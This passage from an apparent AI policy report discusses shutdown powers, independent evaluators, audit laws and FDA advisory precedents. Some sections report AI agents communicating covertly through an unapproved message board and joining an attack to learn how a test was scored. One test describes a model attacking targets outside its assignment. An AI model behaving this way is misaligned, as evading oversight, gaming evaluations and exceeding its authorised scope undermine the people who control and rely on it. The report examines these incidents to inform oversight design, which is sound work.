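Political misuse of shutdown orders is also a realistic concern. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and labelled it a "supply chain risk" to national security. Anthropic won a preliminary victory against the label in federal court on 26 March, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. By September a court had struck down the blacklisting, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The dispute did not involve an emergency shutdown, but a government that has unlawfully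 singled out a company might also be tempted to misuse a shutdown power against it.

Anthropic's draft would guard against misuse of the shutdown power by requiring a judge's approval and barring every other federal body from suspending a model. Anthropic has an interest in these limits because the law would apply to it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

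The FRONTIER Act relies on written reasons, expiry dates and a ban on other federal routes. The ban applies only when officials act on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so they might still be able to issue an export-control order for a different national security reason.

How much delay is tolerable depends on how soon the danger is likely to cause damage. Suppose, for illustration, that officials think an alarm has a 20 percent chance of being genuine, and that a genuine danger would cause $1 billion in damage. If a genuine danger had a 1 percent chance of causing that damage on any given day, running the model for one more day would cost $2 million on average. If the alarm were about an attack already under way, and a real attack had a 50 percent chance of causing the damage that day, waiting the day would cost $100 million on average. These figures leave out deaths, which would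 strengthen the case for acting.

If a full shutdown costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day, the shutdown is worth ordering immediately in the second case but not in the first. An order that disables one function at a cost of $1 million a day is worth issuing in both cases. Officials should therefore start with the narrowest order that would stop the harm, and a law could require them to explain why a narrower one would not work.

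When an unreleased model produces a dangerous test result, officials usually have time to ask a judge before acting. Even for a released model, Anthropic's procedure need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is ready. Officials do need to be able to act before a hearing when an attack is in progress, but that doesn't justify the FRONTIER Act's limit on court review for up to 45 days, because a judge could review the order within a few days while the model stayed off.

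## The part independent experts play in the decisions

A judge or minister deciding whether to stop a model needs evidence from someone other than its developer. Independent experts can provide it, but their influence depends on their role. An expert who tests a model at the developer's invitation has the least power. Others advise the developer before it decides, audit its conduct afterwards, or alert a regulator to a danger. An expert who could veto the model's release would have the most.

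The table orders the main arrangements by the power they give the expert.

| Role and arrangement | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Access | Who gets the findings | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing: UK AI Security Institute | Developer agrees to the tests | UK government | Whatever the developer agrees to | Developer and UK government | Institute publishes some results |
| Testing: EU Code | Developer | Not specified | "Adequate" access, information and time | Developer, then the AI Office | Evaluator controls it, within confidentiality limits |
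| Advising: embedded evaluators | Pledged; terms unclear | Unclear | Inside the company | Unclear | Unclear |
| Auditing: White House accord | Developer | Developer | Unclear | Committee of the developer's board | No known duty |
| Auditing: California's registered auditors | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Set by contract | Developer | No duty |
| Auditing: Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer; state officials can see the report | Developer publishes a summary |
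| Alerting: EU scientific panel | European Commission | European Commission | Information that the Commission obtains, and public sources | AI Office | Members must keep what they obtain confidential |

No independent expert holds a veto over the release of a frontier model in the EU, the US or the UK.

### Testing and advice before a release

The EU Code comes closest to making outside tests compulsory. Under Appendix 3, a developer that signs the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks. It can skip the tests if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than one it has already assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

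The exemption for a failed search could matter a lot, because few organisations can test a frontier model for all four risks. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the letter in its July 2026 analysis of SB 813. Trade groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but supporters of regulation also see a shortage. Singer, Bateman and colleagues concluded that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

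Appendix 3 also leaves the developer to decide what access is "adequate". An evaluator with too little access may be unable to interpret its own results. METR said its "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 made the risks hard to assess, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

Evaluators have clearer rights under the Code after a model's release, but by then people are already using the model. Measure 3.5 gives some evaluators free access to help with monitoring, and stops developers from suing those who test in good faith. Developers can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

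An adviser can influence a release more directly than a tester can, by commenting on the decision itself. Anthropic and OpenAI may be moving towards using such advisers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to host third-party evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could see test results as staff obtain them, hear the arguments about what they mean, and learn about models that the company never releases. But neither company appears to have published terms that settle who pays the evaluators under its pledge, whether they can publish criticism, or whether the chief executive must hear from them before approving a release. Without a right to be heard, an evaluator might not learn of the decision until the company announces it.

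California is considering whether to require such arrangements. Newsom's September order asked officials to study placing evaluators onsite, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). According to the Governor of California's announcement, the recommendations that followed in November would require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

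### Audits after the decision

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. From 2028, each large developer must have an annual audit, and the auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit.

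According to the Assembly committee, the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the act and describe each material deviation and the reason for it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has designated senior staff to run them and given those staff enough power. The report must include the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, while the public gets a high-level summary from the developer.

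An audit would help answer the sixth question in a decision record, which is who made the decision and on whose advice. Illinois requires developers to implement their frameworks as well as publish them, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If a framework promises a review by safety advisers and the chief executive releases a model without one, the auditor should report it. If the advisers reviewed the model but were overruled, the developer followed its procedure and the auditor may have no deviation to report.

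A compliance audit also doesn't assess whether the developer's own threshold is appropriate, so an auditor could confirm that a company applied its threshold correctly even if the threshold was far too high. The findings can come too late as well. If a developer released a model in January 2028 and its auditor reported in December, customers would have used the model for 11 months before officials learned of a problem.

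California regulates the auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. It does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits under SB 1119, also signed in September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Under AB 1405, which covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer during the previous 12 months.

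The act is less strict about auditors' later employment. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. According to the digest on CalMatters, the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. The report goes to the developer, and the auditor must keep a copy for at least ten years.

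SB 813 lets designated verification organisations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee must not depend on the result. Each organisation must report annually to the state on its methods, governance and funding. According to the text on GovBuddy, this report does not have to include findings about any particular model.

The act gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. If a model causes harm and someone sues, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. But this also gives companies a reason to choose an auditor who is unlikely to find much wrong.

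Newsom's order brought forward parts of this system. The state must publish the requirements for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Its registry should also open in 2027, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

The White House accord gives companies even more freedom to choose. Its signatories promise to set up internal controls, give a team the authority to run them, hire an external auditor to check both, and have independent board members review the auditor's reports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes that companies can choose any auditor, including one with no government licence, because rigid licensing could hold the industry back. It also points out that the accord does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a positive audit would protect a company from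 legal action. The auditor could approve a company's controls without judging whether a particular release was safe.

### Alerts to a regulator, and the missing veto

The EU's scientific panel can warn a regulator of a danger without a developer's invitation. The European Commission selects its members, up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model, but it does not have to.

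The panel is the most independent of the arrangements in the table, because its members don't depend on developers for fees or goodwill. It also has the weakest access. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf, but it has no routine way to test an unreleased model, so it will often first suspect a problem from public evidence. The AI Office acted on the panel's advice when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. No formal alert from the panel appears to have become public.

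The proposed FRONTIER Act would combine access for licensed evaluators with a duty to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. According to the Assembly committee, a June draft by the same two sponsors would have had licensed evaluators assess each large developer twice a year, with timely access to unredacted material, staff and records.

Even the industry's strictest proposals mostly don't give experts a veto. In a June essay, Amodei called for qualified third parties to test every model above a computing threshold for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not manipulation. He would leave the power to block a release to a federal agency. The industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed comes closer to an expert veto, because models would eventually have to pass its tests.

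There are good reasons not to give evaluators chosen by developers a veto over releases. A veto would give developers much more to gain from picking a lenient evaluator, and a small evaluator would face enormous pressure over a release worth billions of dollars. The public could not vote out an evaluator who made a bad decision, and could not easily appeal it. A public official can take responsibility for the decision, as long as experts provide the official with evidence that the developer has not filtered.

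### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR investigate how its agents had behaved. METR had access to internal evidence that no outsider could have collected alone, including records of the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other. It published its findings on 26 August.

METR found that agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that more than half had joined an attack that seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. METR published these findings even though they were embarrassing for OpenAI, which is evidence of some independence.

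But METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation and had no legal power to make the company provide documents or make employees available. METR also described its investigation as brief. If OpenAI had left something out, METR might not have known. Investigators with subpoenas can at least demand the missing records, although they may lack METR's skill in interpreting them.

OpenAI decided to run the test without better monitoring weeks before METR reported its findings, so they could not have changed that decision. They could have affected the decision to release GPT-6 Astra, which came eight days after the report, because evidence that agents had coordinated in secret was relevant to whether OpenAI's monitoring was good enough. OpenAI was free to release the model whatever METR found. It does not appear to have said whether it asked METR for a view on the release or how the findings affected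 its decision.

### The UK tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute had a better chance to influence the Astra release because it tested a pre-launch version. The institute gets its funding from the government rather than OpenAI, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to test.

The Next Web (2026) reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* on 28 September, 25 days after the release. In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

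A finding like this can stop a release, as similar behaviour in OpenAI's own tests did for GPT-6.1 Astra. The institute's result weakens any argument that Astra is safe because it follows instructions. It does not prove that OpenAI should have withheld Astra too, because customers received the model with the filters on, and OpenAI could argue that they would block most such attacks.

The publication date doesn't show when OpenAI learned of the result. If the institute shared it before 3 September, OpenAI released the model knowing about it and judged the risk acceptable. If the institute had not finished by then, OpenAI chose not to wait. To tell these quite different decisions apart, readers would need to know when OpenAI received the findings and when it approved the release. A regulator could require developers to disclose both dates, and neither would be useful to an attacker.

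### "Soft pressure" and California's answers

Evaluators admit to a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard from evaluators who feel they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

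Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the problem to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

Pooled funding would solve only part of the problem Saurous described. METR has said in past reports that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. The pressure on METR therefore comes mainly from its need for access. The UK institute is publicly funded but also depends on developers for access, since Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute first. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an evaluator that loses the trust of one also loses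 access to a large share of the models worth testing.

California's expert panel recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or technical skill. It also asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies would no longer choose their own.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that provides good evidence for assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory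 met a pollution limit, and the factories then cut their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show that assigning auditors would have worked on its own. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model could help build a weapon. Even so, the result suggests that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who hires them, and that someone else should repeat the tests that assigned auditors run. Siegel-Singh similarly wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work.

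Licences and assignment would achieve little if the developer could edit the findings before officials saw them. An evaluator could prevent this by sending the unredacted report to the state and the developer at the same time, and publishing a redacted version later. Anthropic's own policy proposals go some way towards this. According to the Assembly committee, evaluators would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with the key claims. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the company freely.

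In a September letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators demanded that evaluators keep full editorial control and that several groups receive the same access as a company's own safety staff. Having several evaluators would help counter soft pressure to stay quiet about a problem, because any evaluator that did so would risk another group finding it.

Making evaluation compulsory has drawbacks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan replies that strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. Her argument is stronger if the law specifies the access and repeat tests required. A law that requires only "an audit" would probably produce the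 problems O'Shaughnessy describes. One of the California panel's ideas could also discourage thorough testing. It would fund public computing with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, which would make each extra test more expensive.

### Evidence from drug regulation

Researchers can use drug regulation to study whether expert advice affects decisions when the experts have no veto. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often consults a committee of outside experts about a new drug. The agency selects the members and screens them for conflicts of interest. The company and the agency's reviewers present their evidence, usually at a public meeting, and the members vote. The FDA then makes the decision and can go against the vote.

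Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, examined 409 meetings of FDA advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88 percent of the votes that the researchers could compare with a decision. When a committee supported a new drug, the agency approved it 97 percent of the time. When a committee opposed one, the agency still approved it 33 percent of the time.

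An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), found more disagreement. From 2008 to 2015, the FDA departed from its committees' recommendations 22 percent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than the committee. Both studies found that the agency usually agreed with its committee, but they cover different years and classify decisions differently, so they do not settle whether the agency or its advisers are more cautious overall.

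Agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees is weaker evidence of the committees' influence than it looks, because both read the same trial data and would often reach the same conclusion independently. Open disagreements are more informative. In November 2020, a committee considered whether the one favourable trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could be accepted as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. Three committee members resigned in protest, and two congressional committees investigated. Because the vote was public, it was obvious that the FDA had overruled its experts, and the agency had to defend its reasons.

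The 88 percent figure should not be used to predict how often AI developers would follow such advice. The FDA does not earn money from the drugs it approves, whereas a developer profits from releasing a model and so has a reason to overrule advice against release. Drug reviewers also have established trial methods and months to study the results, while AI evaluators may get a few days with a model and have no agreed test for some of the risks.

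The public vote would be easier to copy. When a developer releases a model, a regulator could require it to disclose whether its outside evaluators supported the release, opposed it or asked for more time, and to answer any objections. The developer would still decide, but it could no longer overrule its evaluators in private. Evaluators might become more cautious about objecting if the developer chose them, which is another reason for the state to assign them.

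An agency can also reduce the role of advice without rejecting it, by asking for it less often. The FDA's advisory committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. An AI developer that decides which models outsiders may examine can do the same, so a rule requiring developers to consult evaluators would have to specify which models it covers and how long before release the consultation must begin.
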